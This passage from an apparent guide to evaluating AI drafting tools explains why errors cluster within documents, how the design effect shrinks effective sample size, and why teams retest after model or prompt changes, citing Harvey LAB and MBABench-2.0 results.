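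One mistake can affect many items in the same document, so a team that tries to save effort by counting items instead of drafts does not get 400 independent observations from ten 40-item forms. In one Harvey LAB matter, GPT-5.5 read all 11 documents and then wrote about the wrong arbitration award, so it got the parties, the arbitrators and the governing law wrong. One MBABench-2.0 task covers 3,653 days, and if the agent forgets to deduct an expense on one day, the cash balance is wrong on every later day.

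In the legal results, failures cluster strongly within particular matters. Without Parthenon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 82.8% of criteria. If it passed each criterion independently at that rate, it would pass every criterion in a 57-criterion matter about once in 47,000 attempts. Even with the shortest rubric, which has 23 criteria, it would pass them all only about 1.3% of the time. It actually passed every criterion in 11.8% of matters, so its failures must have been concentrated in the others, partly because some matters are harder.

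Statisticians allow for such clustering with the design effect:

effective items = total items / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each document, and ρ measures how similar the results within a document are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all the same). If ρ is 0.2, the 400 items provide only as much information as about 45 independent ones. If none of the 400 has an error, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 7%, compared with 0.75% if all the items were independent. A team can estimate ρ from its own graded drafts, or avoid the problem by counting each document once.

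Repeated drafts of one case have the same weakness. Three hundred narratives about Dana Reyes would show how consistently a model handles her file, but they would reveal little about how it handles a case involving five suspects or a company's accounts. The 300 drafts should come from 300 different cases, or as many as the team can manage.

### Retesting after a change

A new model, prompt, harness or retrieval method requires a new test. An update that helps overall can still make one kind of error more common, as Haiku's coverage failures show. Reasoning settings can matter too. On ten difficult Harvey LAB matters, GPT-5.5 did better at high reasoning effort than at medium, but got worse at the highest setting. At the top settings, accuracy on a few matters fell by more than half.

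Vendors sometimes change the model in a product without notice. The web products and Excel add-ins in MBABench-2.0 show no version numbers, so Poeltl and colleagues recorded the date of every attempt and treat those results as snapshots. They also ran each task only once per agent, so they didn't measure variation between runs. A bank that drafts reports in such a product can't tell from the screen whether it is still using the model it tested. It should record the date of each draft and repeat a small test on a schedule.

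A small test can catch a large decline. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, a test of 30 new drafts has a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 26%, so a team that relies on the rate being under 1% has to repeat the full test of about 300 drafts. Some of the cases should be new each time, because a team that keeps adjusting its prompt to pass the same cases will eventually fit the prompt to those cases better than to its real work.
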